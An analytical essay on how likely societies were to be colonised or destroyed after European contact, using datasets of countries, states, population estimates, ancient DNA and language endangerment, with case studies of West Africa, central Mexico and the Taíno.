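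*Who was colonized and when?* (Ertan, Fiszbein and Putterman, 2016) reports that more developed societies were less likely to be colonised, and tended to be colonised later if at all. This finding held with other measures of development and disease, and when occurrence and timing were estimated jointly. The effects of distance, disease and latitude were less stable across samples of countries. By the study's measure of fit, the complete model accounted for 56% of the variation in who was colonised. The development measures alone accounted for 25%, and geography and disease alone for about 50%.

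The 85% base rate is therefore an average of cases with very different risks. It understates the prospects of a society with a long history of farming and statehood and overstates those of a foraging society.

The evidence on who escaped is thin, and it concerns only escape from Western Europeans. The 2012 sample contains just 19 countries that avoided colonisation by that definition, and seven of them had been under Russian rule. Ertan and colleagues concede that Western powers might have colonised some of these countries if the Russian and Ottoman empires had not existed. They found similar results when they excluded the former Soviet countries, but that leaves only 12 escapes. They also name Korea among the advanced societies that Europe never annexed. Korea's long history of statehood may have helped to keep Europeans out, but it did not prevent Japan from annexing the country in 1910.

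### Societies with no present-day country

All these datasets share a bias that changing the definitions or dates cannot remove. They include a society only if its territory is now a sovereign country or part of one, and they record the country's outcome, whatever happened to the society. This is a form of survivorship bias, the error of judging a process only by the cases that survived it. All 128 of Becker's colonised countries are independent because the dataset includes only sovereign countries. Places still under outside rule, such as New Caledonia and Puerto Rico, have no row, and a people that died out cannot have one.

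Hawaii was an internationally recognised kingdom until settlers overthrew its queen in 1893, and the United States annexed it in 1898. COLDAT includes Hawaii in the row for the United States, where colonial rule runs from 1607 to 1783. That period ends more than a century before Hawaii lost its independence, and before the United States took most of the land west of the Appalachians from its native inhabitants. Zanzibar became independent from Britain in 1963 and merged with Tanganyika the next year to form Tanzania. COLDAT leaves out Zanzibar's colonial history because Zanzibar is too small a part of Tanzania to meet the 5% threshold.

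Where the population changed, the people who gained independence may not be descendants of the people who were first colonised. Jamaica's row in the table shows Spanish rule from 1509, British rule from 1655 and independence in 1962. The Taíno, who lived there when the Spanish arrived, had almost vanished as a community by the time the British came, and most of those who gained self-government in 1962 were descendants of enslaved Africans. Ertan and colleagues noted in 2012 that the colonisers' descendants often became independent, so that colonisation "was never really reversed". Their data nevertheless use present-day countries as the unit, as does *Land productivity and colonization* (2022), a later study of the timing of colonisation in 136 countries.

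Merging many societies into one row also reduces the number of cases. Nigeria is one case, which came under British rule in 1899, according to COLDAT, and left it in 1960. Its territory had contained the Sokoto Caliphate, the kingdom of Benin and many smaller polities, none of which regained its sovereignty. Australia is also one case, although hundreds of Aboriginal peoples lived there when the British arrived. Merging probably weakens the estimated link between early development and colonisation too, because it groups the foraging peoples most exposed to conquest into a few large countries.

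The bias can also overstate losses. Cape Verde, São Tomé and Príncipe, Mauritius and the Seychelles are counted as colonised countries, but they had no inhabitants before Europeans reached them, so there was no weaker society to conquer. Without these four, Becker's share is 124 of 147, or 84%. This correction is tiny, whereas the number of vanished polities and peoples is large and cannot be estimated from the country data.

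Hensel's *The ICOW Colonial History Data Set* covers every state that was on the Correlates of War list at any point between 1816 and 2018, so it includes some states that no longer exist, such as Zanzibar. It also records rule by any power, European or not, as well as secessions and mergers. Version 1.1, from 2018, does not yet give the years each power ruled, so it cannot replace COLDAT for measuring how long colonial rule lasted.

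Inclusion in that list still depends on recognition by other states. Under the definition Becker quotes, a state must belong to the League of Nations or the United Nations, or else have more than 500,000 people and receive diplomatic missions from two major powers. A kingdom that fell before Europeans sent it ambassadors does not qualify, however long it had governed itself. To count such cases, researchers need lists of the states that existed at the time of contact.

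## Counts of the states and kingdoms that existed at the time

Lists of the states that existed in 1820 differ almost tenfold in length. The Correlates of War list has 23 states for that year, all of them in Europe and the Americas. The International System(s) Dataset (ISD), by the political scientists Charles Butcher and Ryan Griffiths, has about 219. *Before Colonization*, an Asian Review of Books review of a 2025 book based on the ISD, gives both figures and reports that the two counts converge around the First World War. By then, most of the states that appear only in the longer list had lost their independence. Because the shorter list never included these states, it omits most colonial conquests of states.

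### Rules for admitting states

For years before 1920, the Correlates of War Project's *State System Membership (v2024)* (2025) lists a state only if it had more than 500,000 people and diplomatic missions with both Britain and France. Membership thus depended on the two largest colonial powers. Many African and Asian rulers signed treaties with them but had no permanent mission.

The political scientist Tanisha Fazal loosened this rule in *State Membership in the International System*. She kept the population threshold but accepted a treaty of alliance, commerce or navigation with Britain or France in place of a mission. This added some polities and gave many others an earlier starting date.

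The ISD counts states whether or not they had dealings with Europe. *Introducing the International System(s) Dataset (ISD), 1816–2011* (Griffiths and Butcher 2013) presented the first version, which had 363 states. The number existing at one time fell from 134 in 1816 to a low in 1912. The second version lowered the minimum population from 100,000 to 10,000 and has 482 states for 1816 to 2016. *Codebook International System(s) Dataset (ISD), Version 2* (Butcher and Griffiths 2020) also requires a state to have autonomy over a specific population and sovereignty that is either uncontested or acknowledged by the relevant international actors.

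The choice of list can reverse the long-run trend in the number of states. Papanikos (2026), in *The Long Run Trend in Sovereign State Proliferation*, counts 36 sovereign states in 1820 and 195 in 2020. Butcher and Griffiths (2025), in *Before Colonization*, find that there were more states in 1825 than today.

Even the longer list covers only some of the societies that Europeans met. It starts in 1816, three centuries after the fall of the Aztec and Inca empires. It also leaves out peoples without a state, who made up much of the population of Africa and all of Aboriginal Australia. The second version added 120 entries, none of them in the Americas, although some Native American powers remained self-governing long after 1816.

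### Rates of state death

Fazal defines state death as the formal loss of control over foreign policy to another state. Knowt's *State Death in the International System*, a set of student notes on Fazal's 2004 article, reports that 50 of 202 states (25%) died by this definition between 1816 and 2003, 35 of them violently. Buffer states, which lie between two rival powers, were much more likely to die than others, while a state's own power was only weakly related to its survival. That last result is poor evidence about colonial conquest, because the sample contains few of the African and Asian states that faced the greatest differences in power.

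Violent state death almost ceased after 1945. Fazal's *State Death* (2007) attributes this to a US-backed norm against conquest, and warns that such deaths could become common again if American power or preferences change. It also reports that nearly half of the states on the map in 1816 no longer exist. This is much higher than 25%, mainly because the 202 states include the many countries that became independent after 1945 and never faced the earlier risk. Neither figure is a rate of colonial conquest, because many of the states that disappeared were German or Italian and became part of Germany or Italy.

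The ISD implies a higher rate. Between 193 and 196 states are independent today, so about 287 of its 482 entries, or 60%, have ended. Each entry is a continuous period of independence, so a state that lost its independence and regained it has more than one. The kingdom of Gianyar, on Bali, has three. The 60% is therefore a share of periods of independence, and some of the states that lost independence later regained it. Korea and Cambodia, for example, "died" and were later "resurrected", in Butcher and Griffiths's terms.

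All 120 states added in the second version no longer exist, and 118 of them had ended by the end of 1911. The other two were Jabal Shammar in Arabia, which ended in 1921, and Aussa in Ethiopia, which ended in 1944. The lack of survivors partly reflects how the list grew, since states that survived, such as Siam and Ethiopia, were large enough to appear in earlier lists. Seventeen of the 120 were small German and Italian states. Of the other 103, 56 ended between 1880 and 1911, at the height of European expansion.

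In *Colonization*, an interview about the book, Griffiths (2025) says the loss of these states may be the largest state extinction in history. Non-European powers caused some of these losses. Siam destroyed the kingdom of Vientiane in 1827, and Afghan rulers took Herat in 1863. The ISD records how each state ended and distinguishes colonisation by an empire that did not border the state from other kinds of conquest. A base rate for colonial contact should use that distinction, although doing so would group Russia's conquest of Dagestan with Siam's conquest of Vientiane.

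### Cliopatria and the size of states

Cliopatria, an open dataset of historical borders, extends the record back to 3400 BCE. *Cliopatria* (Bennett, Mutch and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 1,600 political entities, and the current version has over 1,800, according to the *Cliopatria* page of Seshat, the historical databank that includes the dataset. Each entry gives an entity's borders and area, and the years in which it held that territory. The dataset began as 508 hand-drawn maps, each for a particular year, which the researchers converted into digital shapes.

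With these data, researchers can include sixteenth-century conquests, weight states by area and measure losses that fall short of state death. Qing China, for example, survived the second half of the nineteenth century but lost 14% of its land, shrinking from 12.1 million km² in 1850 to 10.4 million in 1900. A count of state deaths would not include this loss.

Cliopatria's figures for the areas of states closely match independent estimates where these exist. Its borders are less certain, and the dataset has no way to show how uncertain each one is. British India appears both as its own entity and as part of a larger British Empire, so researchers have to avoid counting the same territory twice.

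The rules for inclusion bias any count of survival. With rare exceptions, a polity must have covered at least 5,000 km² and lasted at least 50 years. In the ISD, the Yoruba state of Ibadan lasted from 1862 to 1893 and the Tokolor empire, further west, from 1848 to 1893. Applied strictly, the 50-year rule would exclude both because they fell so soon, and a survival rate calculated from the remaining states would be too high.

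### West Africa from 1850

West Africa had many states in 1850 and came under European rule late, so it allows a fairly direct comparison between polities and present-day countries. The second version of the ISD added 21 states there that existed in 1850, from Walo on the Senegal River to Adamawa in what are now Nigeria and Cameroon. The sample has 27 states: these 21, two others that the codebook dates (Tokolor and Fouta Djallon), and four well-known ones (Asante, Dahomey, the Sokoto Caliphate and Liberia).

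Walo was the first of the 27 to lose its independence, in 1855. Dahomey followed in 1894, Asante in 1900 and Sokoto in 1903, according to Wikipedia's *List of African territories and states by date of colonization*. Brakna, in today's Mauritania, was the last, in 1905. Only Liberia, which Black settlers from the United States had founded, was still independent in 1914.

| Unit in West Africa | Number of cases | Independent in 1914 | Independent today |
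|---|---|---|---|
| States that existed in 1850 | 27 | 1 (4%) | 1 (4%) |
| Present-day countries | 16 | 1 (6%) | 16 (100%) |

The sample is incomplete, but the states missing from it, such as Bornu and Segou, had also lost their independence by 1914, so adding them would lower the first row slightly. The two units give nearly the same rate with a cutoff date of 1914 but opposite rates with a cutoff date of today, because the colonies became independent and the states they had replaced did not. Eleven of the 27 states lay wholly or partly in what is now Nigeria, which is a single case in COLDAT. The kingdom of Benin was also in what is now Nigeria, so the present-day Republic of Benin, which contains the heartland of Dahomey, is not its successor.

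Five of the 26 lost states fell to other African powers. Ibadan defeated Ijaye in 1862 and Ijesa in 1870, Fouta Djallon defeated Kaabu in 1867, Samori Ture took the Sise empire in 1881, and Dahomey destroyed Ketu in 1886. Europeans therefore ended the independence of at most 21 of the 27 states, or 78%. All five might have come under European rule anyway, since their conquerors had by 1900.

Some of these states would probably have ended even without Europeans nearby. Bennett and colleagues found that most polities, including the largest, lasted only a few centuries. If states last 250 years on average and face the same risk of ending every year, about 23% will end within 64 years (1 − e^(−64/250)). This is close to the 19% that fell to African neighbours between 1850 and 1914. The calculation is rough, but it shows that any rate of state death includes some ordinary turnover.

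### Rulers who kept their thrones

In India, the main difficulty is deciding when a state ended. The ISD gives end dates of 1817 for Tonk, 1818 for Jaisalmer and Kishangarh, and 1819 for Dhar. Around those years, their rulers accepted British protection and gave up control of their foreign relations. But they and the rulers of several hundred other princely states kept their thrones and much of their internal authority until independent India absorbed their states after 1947.

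The date when Jaisalmer ceased to be a state depends on the test used. Britain took control of its foreign policy in 1818, but Jaisalmer kept its internal government until India ended it in 1949, two years after India's own independence. A count that starts in 1850 therefore leaves Jaisalmer out if the test is foreign policy, but includes it as a survivor in 1914 if the test is internal government.

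The same problem affects West Africa. Britain exiled the king of Benin in 1897 but allowed his son to take the throne in 1914. Asante, Sokoto, Egba, Ijebu and Ouagadougou also have royal houses today, although none is sovereign. At least six of the 26 lost states therefore survive as monarchies. Griffiths similarly points out that many states did not simply disappear and that colonial governments sometimes drew on their institutions.

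Indirect rule also depended on how strong a state had been. *The Autocratic Legacy of Early Statehood* (Hariri, 2012) argued that some non-European states were strong enough to resist colonisation and that others had enough administration for colonisers to rule through it. In less developed states, colonisers more often brought in their own institutions and settlers. Recording both forms of colonial rule as state death hides a large difference in what the weaker side kept.

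One solution is to record a change of status instead of a death. Dedinger and Girard do this in GeoPolHist, a dataset that tracks whether each political entity since 1816 was sovereign. A protectorate can then stay in the data after it loses control of its foreign policy.

### Confederations, tributaries and the weight of a case

Butcher and Griffiths found that most non-Western states in the nineteenth century ruled through vassals who had considerable autonomy. Borders were vague, and two rulers could have authority over the same place. So it is often unclear whether an empire and its tributaries count as one case or many.

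In *A Precolonial Paradox*, Wilfahrt (2025) had to decide which polities counted as states for an atlas of nineteenth-century sub-Saharan Africa, which includes 248. A polity qualifies if it had a lasting elite, collected revenue and had an administration that could organise cooperation across its territory. Nso, in Cameroon, is included because its ruler could command its largely autonomous chiefdoms in war. Nanumba, in Ghana, is excluded because its three most powerful chiefs failed to act together when German forces arrived.

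Wilfahrt counts the emirates of Sokoto and Adamawa separately because they acted largely on their own and those of Adamawa often fought each other, but calls the choice discretionary. The atlas leaves out areas that only occasionally paid tribute. In the West African sample, dividing Sokoto into about thirty emirates would lower the share of states still independent in 1914 from 4% to 2%. The effect is small because nearly every state had the same outcome. It would be larger in a region where some states fell and others survived.

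New Zealand shows how forming a confederation can increase the count of state deaths. The ISD lists four Māori polities, Ngapuhi, Waikato, Mataatua and Wanganui, as ending on 28 October 1835, when northern chiefs declared a united, independent New Zealand. It lists that state separately, as ending in February 1840 with the Treaty of Waitangi between Māori chiefs and Britain. This makes five state deaths in under five years, although Waikato Māori governed most of their own land until British troops invaded in 1863.

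Counting every state equally also gives some small places great influence. Bali, an island of less than 6,000 km², accounts for 11 of the 120 entries added to the ISD, while China is one case. Cliopatria's minimum area, applied strictly, would remove every Balinese kingdom. Whether to weight states equally or by population depends on whether the question is about the prospects of a typical state or a typical person. Like Britain's Indian subjects, neighbouring states are not fully separate observations. For example, the Dutch conquered the Balinese kingdoms of Badung and Tabanan in the same 1906 campaign.

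## Population collapse, descent and the survival of peoples

Counts of states don't measure the survival of peoples, because a state could fall while most of its people lived on, and a people without a state could die out without changing the count. Researchers study survival by estimating populations before and after contact and by comparing ancient DNA with that of living people. The heaviest known losses followed the arrival of Europeans in the Americas, but estimates of how many people lived there beforehand differ at least tenfold.

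### Estimates of the American population in 1492

Nobody took a census of the Americas before Europeans came. In central Mexico the first comprehensive one dates from 1568, almost fifty years after Cortés landed. Historians therefore work backwards from reports of army sizes, tribute lists, baptism records and the remains of houses. To turn a tribute list into a population, they have to assume how much each household paid, how many people lived in it and how many paid nothing. If the highest reasonable value for each of these three is twice the lowest, the highest population estimate will be eight times the lowest. One reassessment of the tribute records for central Mexico gave a range of 2.2 to 28 million.

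The lowest estimates treat early colonial censuses as a fair guide to the population before contact, so they leave out everyone who died before the count. Some of the highest take the population at a later low point and scale it up by an assumed percentage loss. If a population fell to 500,000, a 90% loss implies that it began at 5 million, and a 95% loss implies 10 million. These estimates can't also be used as evidence of how large the loss was.

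Curtin's *The World and the West* (2000) notes that recent high estimates are often ten times the low ones, and that some historians favour high figures because they value Native American civilisations highly. Book and Sword's *The Population of the Americas in 1492 is Disputed* (2025) puts the disagreement at a factor of 20. It quotes a 1978 atlas of population history that accepted one million people north of the Rio Grande, while other scholars had suggested 20 million.

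### The loss by 1600

Koch, Brierley and colleagues (2019), in *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying*, combined 119 published population estimates for seven regions. They wanted to know whether forest growing back on abandoned farmland could explain a fall in atmospheric carbon dioxide in the 1500s and early 1600s. They added up the estimates in every possible combination, without judging their quality. The median total for 1492 was 60.5 million people, and half of the combinations fell between 44.8 and 78.2 million.

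That range is probably too narrow, because adding every combination assumes that errors in different regions are unrelated. Some scholars estimated several regions. Ángel Rosenblat gave very low figures for Mexico, Central America and Amazonia, and Henry Dobyns gave very high ones for Mexico, Central America and North America. If Rosenblat's approach is wrong for one region, it is probably wrong for the others too.

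Only seven regional estimates covered the years after 1600, too few for the same method, so Koch and colleagues used the median of published totals for the whole hemisphere, which was six million. Subtracting this from 60.5 million gave 54.5 million deaths, or 90% of the population. The 54.5 million is actually the fall in population, not the number of deaths, since everyone alive in 1492 would have died by 1600 anyway.

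Their range for the loss, 87% to 92%, reflects uncertainty about the population in 1492 but not in 1600. Two other datasets in the same paper put the population in 1600 at 9.7 and 14.2 million, which would make the loss 84% or 77%. Earlier published estimates of the loss ranged from 31% to 96%.

A loss of around 90% is much higher than a single epidemic usually causes, but the Americas suffered many epidemics. If eight new diseases arrive in turn and each kills 30% of the people still alive, 94% of the original population will die. Some local evidence also fits a loss of this size. In the Jemez province, in what is now the southwestern United States, archaeologists found that the population fell by 87% between 1541 and 1640. Koch and colleagues treat epidemics as the main cause, but accept that war, enslavement and famine killed people directly and made the diseases deadlier.

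### Central Mexico at its low point and today

The evidence is better for the years after colonial officials began counting. Curtin gives central Mexico about four million Indians in 1570 and two million in 1700. Koch and colleagues cite lower figures: 2.7 million in 1568 and a low of 1.5 million in 1650. Together, the two series suggest that recovery had begun by 1700, although the second series starts about a third lower.

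Deaths caused only part of the decline after 1570. Over the same 130 years, the number of whites and mestizos (people of mixed descent) grew from 57,000 to 400,000. Most early Spanish immigrants were men, so many of their children had Native mothers. When officials recorded these children as mestizos, the next generation of Indians in the census was smaller.

DNA provides a check independent of Spanish records. Geneticists can estimate a population's effective size, which is roughly the number of breeding people needed to produce the genetic patterns they observe. *The Legacy of Infectious Disease Exposure on the Genomic Diversity*, a study of 33 Indigenous people from southern Mexico, found that their ancestors' effective size fell from about 94,100 to 4,800, a drop of 95%. The low point came about 200 years ago, well after the low in the colonial counts. Because the sample is small and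 the margins of error are wide, the study is better evidence that a severe collapse happened than of when it happened.

If central Mexico started with 20 million people, a common estimate, it had lost 93% of them by 1650, equivalent to halving every 35 years. At that pace, fewer than 1,000 would have been left by about 2020. Instead, 7.4 million Mexicans speak an indigenous language today. In the broadest survey, 39.2 million identify as indigenous, about twice the usual estimate for all of Mexico before the conquest. An observer in 1650 would have judged Mexico's Native peoples close to destruction, but many of them have survived.

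No single cutoff date solves this problem, because populations reached their low points at different times. In the Inca heartland in Peru and Bolivia, the population fell from perhaps nine million to about 670,000 in 1620. North of the Rio Grande, the Native population reached its low point of half a million around 1925, according to the atlas that Book and Sword quotes. By then, central Mexico's Native population had been growing for more than two centuries.

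### Deaths in wars of colonial expansion

The best-known figure for later conquests is Etemad's estimate, cited in MacDonald's *Civilized Barbarism* (2023), that wars of colonial expansion killed 25 to 30 million people, 95% of them civilians. Etemad's study begins in the eighteenth century, so the estimate leaves out the collapse in Mexico, Peru and the Caribbean. It also excludes later revolts and wars of independence, because it covers only wars of expansion.

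Deaths from disease outside these wars are also omitted, though in some regions they mattered more than the fighting. Baripedia's *Costs of the second European expansion (18th-20th centuries)*, a set of notes on Etemad's lectures, reports that Oceania's population fell by about 80% and attributes losses on this scale mainly to disease.

A death toll is also a poor measure of whether peoples survived. Thirty million is more than half of Koch and colleagues' figure for the Americas but only about 5% of the 569 million people who lived in colonies in 1914. A people of several million could lose hundreds of thousands in a war and survive as a community, while a few hundred deaths could end a small island people and hardly change the world total.

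### The migration matrix

The economists Louis Putterman and David Weil started with present-day populations and traced their ancestry back. devecondata's *World Migration Matrix, 1500-2000* (2017) describes the dataset that Putterman and colleagues built. For each of 165 countries, the dataset gives the share of the 2000 population's ancestors who lived in each of 172 present-day countries around 1500. Someone with ancestors from two continents counts toward the shares for both.

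The local share of ancestry varies widely between countries. In India it is 97.9%, according to a column on VoxEU, an economics website. About 77% of Singapore's ancestry comes from China and about 45% of Fiji's comes from India, so the local share is at most 23% in Singapore and 55% in Fiji. Most countries in Europe and Asia have a high local share, as India does, while the populations of the Americas and Australia descend mainly from immigrants.

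The local share can be low because many people immigrated, even if the earlier inhabitants did not die. Singapore grew from a small settlement into a large port, and British rulers brought Indian labourers to Fiji's plantations. Native Fijians are still a people with their own language. Suppose two countries each have 100,000 inhabitants. In the first, half of them die, but the survivors' descendants restore the population and nobody immigrates, so the local share is 100%. In the second, nobody dies as a result of contact, but 300,000 settlers arrive and the local share falls to 25%.

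The matrix also follows modern borders, so Native Americans whom the United States forced from Georgia to Oklahoma count as having local ancestors, even though they lost their land. Several small peoples could have vanished from India without noticeably changing its 97.9%. The matrix is therefore good evidence of how far immigrants replaced a country's population, but not of how many of its peoples survived.

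### The Taíno

The Taíno of the large Caribbean islands are a standard example of a people that colonisation wiped out. Columbus reached Hispaniola (now Haiti and the Dominican Republic) in 1492. The friar Bartolomé de las Casas later wrote that the island had held four million people. The first island-wide census, in 1508, counted 60,000. Only 250 Indigenous people were left by 1540, according to a census cited in Fernlund's *The Myth of Millions*. Curtin writes that disease had virtually wiped out the Native communities of the Caribbean by the early 1600s, and that most disappeared as distinct communities but left some genetic trace.

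Modern estimates of Hispaniola's population in 1492 range from 60,000 to eight million. *A genetic history of the pre-contact Caribbean* (Fernandes, Sirak and colleagues, 2021) bases its estimate on ancient DNA rather than Spanish reports, using 174 newly analysed individuals and 89 from earlier studies. People in a small population are more likely to share recent ancestors, so they have more long stretches of DNA in common. The researchers used these stretches to estimate an effective population size of about 3,100 for Hispaniola and Puerto Rico together, with a likely range of 1,530 to 8,150. The actual population is typically three times the effective size and at most about ten times, which gives 9,000 to 31,000 people from the central estimate and up to 81,500 from the top of the range.

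Fernlund, who argues for low numbers throughout the Americas, concludes that Hispaniola had about 30,000 people in 1492. But the 1508 census counted twice that many after sixteen years of Spanish rule. Either the census was badly wrong or the lower genetic estimates are too low. The effective population size is an average over roughly twenty generations before the sampled people lived, so it could miss population growth shortly before Columbus arrived. *Sobre la población aborigen de Boriquén (Puerto Rico)* (2002) notes another estimate, based on Puerto Rico's size and Taíno farming methods, that allowed for up to 60,000 people on that island alone. The genetic evidence makes millions very unlikely, but it does not establish a figure of 30,000.

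This dispute greatly changes the estimated number of deaths but hardly changes the conclusion about the community's fate, because a fall to 250 is a loss of 99.2% from a starting population of 30,000 and 99.99% from one of four million.

The Taíno nevertheless have many living descendants. Fernandes and colleagues estimate that Indigenous ancestry averages about 4% in Cuba, 6% in the Dominican Republic and 14% in Puerto Rico. Some of this ancestry, but not all, could come from Indigenous people who moved to the islands in colonial times. The researchers found a maternal lineage known only from the Caribbean in both ancient islanders and a modern Puerto Rican. *Continuity and discontinuity in Native American populations*, a review of ancient and modern DNA, also describes maternal lineages that have persisted in Puerto Rico since before contact.

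A few hundred Indigenous survivors could account for the 14%, because the founding population was small. *Ancestry-specific recent effective population size in the Americas* found that the Puerto Rican population, including its European and African ancestors, once had an effective size of only about 1,000. Puerto Rico had 3.7 million inhabitants in 2010, so their combined Indigenous ancestry was equivalent to about 520,000 people. That is six times the highest genetic estimate of the population of Puerto Rico and Hispaniola together before contact.

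Some Puerto Ricans also claim an Indigenous identity. The number who identified as "Indian" in the census rose from 13,336 in 2000 to 19,510 in 2010. In *Rejoinder to Roberto “Mukaro” Borrero’s A Taíno Response*, part of an exchange with a defender of Taíno survival, Haslip-Viera (2011) points out that this was less than 1% of the population and that the census's American racial categories fit Puerto Rico badly. The rise was too fast to come from births alone, so many people must have changed how they described themselves. That does not show their claims are false, since families may have had reasons to hide an Indigenous identity earlier.

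Whether the Taíno are extinct depends on the test.

| Test of extinction | Result for the Taíno |
|---|---|
| No living descendants | Not extinct |
| No continuous community | Extinct in most historians' accounts, which some present-day Taíno dispute |
| Nobody claims the identity | Not extinct |

If destruction means the end of a living community, the second test applies, and the Taíno probably count as destroyed. They also count as assimilated, because their descendants became part of other peoples.

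### What descent can and cannot prove

DNA can disprove the claim that a people left no descendants, and it can sometimes show how thoroughly one population replaced another. The ancestors of the Taíno came from South America at least 1,700 years ago and replaced more than 98% of the earlier ancestry on most of the large Caribbean islands. In western Cuba the earlier population lasted until about the time of European contact, but Fernandes and colleagues found even marginal evidence of its ancestry today in only one Cuban municipality. That population came much closer than the Taíno to leaving no descendants.

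Finding no genetic trace of a people is weaker evidence than finding one. Twenty generations back, a person's family tree has about a million places, and most of the ancestors who fill them contribute no detectable DNA to that person. A few survivors of a vanished people could therefore have living descendants whom no genetic test would identify.

Descent cannot show that a community continued. *Reconstructed Lost Native American Populations from Eastern Brazil* used DNA from living Brazilians of mixed ancestry to reconstruct the genomes of Native populations that no longer exist as separate groups. In South Africa, the Khoisan, the original inhabitants of the Cape, mixed with European settlers and with enslaved people from around the Indian Ocean. Curtin traces the present Cape Coloured community to this mixture. It has more than three million people, most of whom speak Afrikaans at home.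 The original peoples in both cases have many descendants, but this does not show that they survived as peoples.

A people can also survive when much of its ancestry comes from elsewhere. The Garifuna of St Vincent have African as well as Indigenous ancestors, and *Genetic Diversity in the Lesser Antilles* found that African and European male lineages had replaced many Indigenous ones in the island communities it studied. These communities still regard themselves as Indigenous, so no percentage of ancestry can be used to decide when a people has ended. Fernandes and colleagues also warn against treating genetic ancestry as identity.

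### The share of peoples destroyed

No agreed list of destroyed peoples exists, and researchers could not compile a complete one now. In parts of the Americas epidemics travelled ahead of the explorers, so some peoples may have disappeared before any European wrote down their names. Some recorded names cover several peoples, or are one of several names for the same people. Explorers in the 1530s described dense Iroquoian settlements in eastern North America that later disappeared, but researchers cannot tell from an abandoned village whether its inhabitants died, moved away or joined their neighbours. Officials have also wrongly declared peoples extinct. When Truganini, an Aboriginal woman, died in 1876, British colonists in Tasmania called her the last of her people, but thousands of Tasmanians identify as Aboriginal today.

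Population losses cannot be used to work out how many peoples disappeared, because a 90% fall in population does not mean that 90% of peoples were lost. After such a fall, a people of 100,000 still has 10,000 members, while a people of 1,000 has only 100, who may have to join another group to find spouses or defend themselves. But even very small groups sometimes survive, such as the Xinguano of Brazil, who numbered only about 500 in the 1950s.

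Any overall share must therefore rest on assumptions. The table below uses round numbers of peoples, loosely guided by the number of known languages. It counts a people as destroyed if its community ended, even if it left some descendants. The percentages for each region are estimates based on judgement.

| Region | Assumed number of peoples | Destroyed, low | Destroyed, middle | Destroyed, high |
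|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americas | 2,000 | 15% | 30% | 50% |
| Australia and Pacific islands | 500 | 10% | 25% | 40% |
| Africa, Asia and New Guinea | 5,000 | 0.5% | 1.5% | 3% |
| All | 7,500 | 5% | 11% | 18% |

The range for the Americas is wide because the Native peoples of the Caribbean and many lowland coasts fared far worse than those of highland Mexico and Peru. The figures for Africa and Asia are low because most people there already had some immunity to the diseases Europeans carried, and because few Europeans settled there. On the eve of the Second World War, Europeans made up 0.1% of the population of colonised Asia and 0.4% of that of sub-Saharan Africa, according to Baripedia.

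A reasonable estimate is therefore that about one in ten contacted peoples was destroyed, with a plausible range of one in twenty to one in five. If the Americas had 1,000 peoples instead of 2,000, the middle estimate would fall from 11% to 8%. The choice of reference class matters more. Excluding Africa, Asia and New Guinea raises the middle estimate to 29%, with a range of 14% to 48%.

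## Language loss and cultural assimilation as measures of survival

Linguists have catalogued most of the languages people speak today, and their lists are the closest thing researchers have to a census of peoples. Children can only learn a language from a community that uses it, so if children still learn a language, the people it belongs to have usually survived as a group. Language is also easier to measure than identity, as the conflicting Mexican surveys showed. But it is an imperfect measure of survival, because some peoples have survived without their language and some languages have spread to people outside the group that first spoke them.

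### How linguists grade language loss

The number of speakers is a poor guide to whether a language will last. *Global predictors of language endangerment and the future of linguistic diversity* (Bromham, Dinnage and colleagues, 2021) gives the examples of Neko and Mato, two Papuan languages that have only hundreds of speakers but are not endangered. Domari, an Indo-European language with over a quarter of a million speakers, is endangered because many parents no longer pass it on. Most scholars regard transmission from parents to children as the key test, according to the *Endangered Languages* page of Ethnologue, a widely used catalogue of the world's languages.

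In *Assessing Endangerment*, Lewis and Simons (2010) built the 13-level Expanded Graded Intergenerational Disruption Scale (EGIDS) around this test. Its top levels describe languages that governments, schools or traders use. The lower levels follow a language as it disappears, roughly one generation at a time.

| EGIDS level | Label | Who speaks the language |
|---|---|---|
| 6a | Vigorous | All generations, and children learn it at home |
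| 6b | Threatened | All generations, but only some parents pass it on |
| 7 | Shifting | Parents, who do not pass it on |
| 8a | Moribund | Grandparents |
| 8b | Nearly extinct | A few old people, who seldom have a chance to use it |
| 9 | Dormant | Nobody fluently, but a community still identifies with it |
| 10 | Extinct | Nobody, and no community identifies with it |

Ethnologue began to separate dormant from extinct languages after members of ethnic groups wrote in to object to the word "extinct" for their languages, which had no first-language speakers left. UNESCO's scale classes both as extinct. Anyone using languages to count peoples needs the distinction, because a people whose language is dormant (level 9 on Ethnologue's scale) still exists, but one whose language is extinct (level 10) may not.

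### How many languages have died

Simons and Lewis (2013), in *A global profile of language development versus language endangerment*, applied the scale to all 7,480 known languages that were alive in 1950. A script first assigned each language a level based on its description in Ethnologue. If the description gave no clue, they followed UNESCO's atlas of endangered languages, and if that gave none, they classed the language as vigorous. Field reviewers and editors then checked the results, lowering 47% of the estimates and raising 8%. The default was evidently too optimistic, and it may still hide losses among languages that no reviewer knew well.

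Simons and Lewis found that 377 of the languages (5%) were extinct. Another 904 (12%) were dying. Only grandparents, or nobody, spoke them fluently, so parents could no longer pass them on at home. A further 1,481 (20%) were in trouble, at level 6b or 7. The loss since 1950 is 5% if only extinct languages count, 17% if dying ones count too, and 37% if those in trouble are included.

The Catalogue of Endangered Languages, a separate project, also scores languages on the number of speakers, whether that number is falling, and where people use the language. *New Knowledge* (Campbell, Heaton and colleagues) reported that 3,176 of about 6,909 living languages (46%) were endangered and that 639 known languages had died. It also found that about one language is lost every three months, far below the often-repeated rate of one every two weeks.

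Of the 639 dead languages, 227 died after 1960 began and 383 died earlier, while the other 29 have no clear date. Campbell and colleagues took this as proof that extinction has accelerated. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because linguists recorded nearly all recent deaths, but even the names of many languages that died in the sixteenth century are unknown. The same data showed a steady rate of extinction across recent decades.

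Counting language families instead of languages also raises the rate of loss. The 639 dead languages are 8% of all known languages, living and dead, but 24% of language families (100 of roughly 420) have died out completely. Many of these families consisted of a single language, so they died out when that language did.

More recent figures are similar. Al Jazeera's *Where are the most endangered languages in the world?* (2026) cites Ethnologue's count of 7,159 living languages, 3,193 (45%) of them endangered, plus 337 dormant and 454 extinct languages. Seifart et al. (2018) merged Ethnologue's data with those of UNESCO and the Catalogue and counted about 3,660 endangered languages, more than half of all living languages.

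All these counts start from recorded languages. In July 2026 the cognitive scientist Damian Blasi, the linguist Claire Bowern and colleagues published a simulation in *Science* intended to include unrecorded languages too. They estimated the typical size of a language community from 171 present-day hunter-gatherer societies, applied it to the world's population 12,000 years ago, and modelled how languages multiplied and disappeared afterwards. KSL's *Study documents a precipitous decline in the number of languages* reports a peak of 30,000 to more than 75,000 languages, compared with about 7,500 today. That is a net fall of 75% to 90%.

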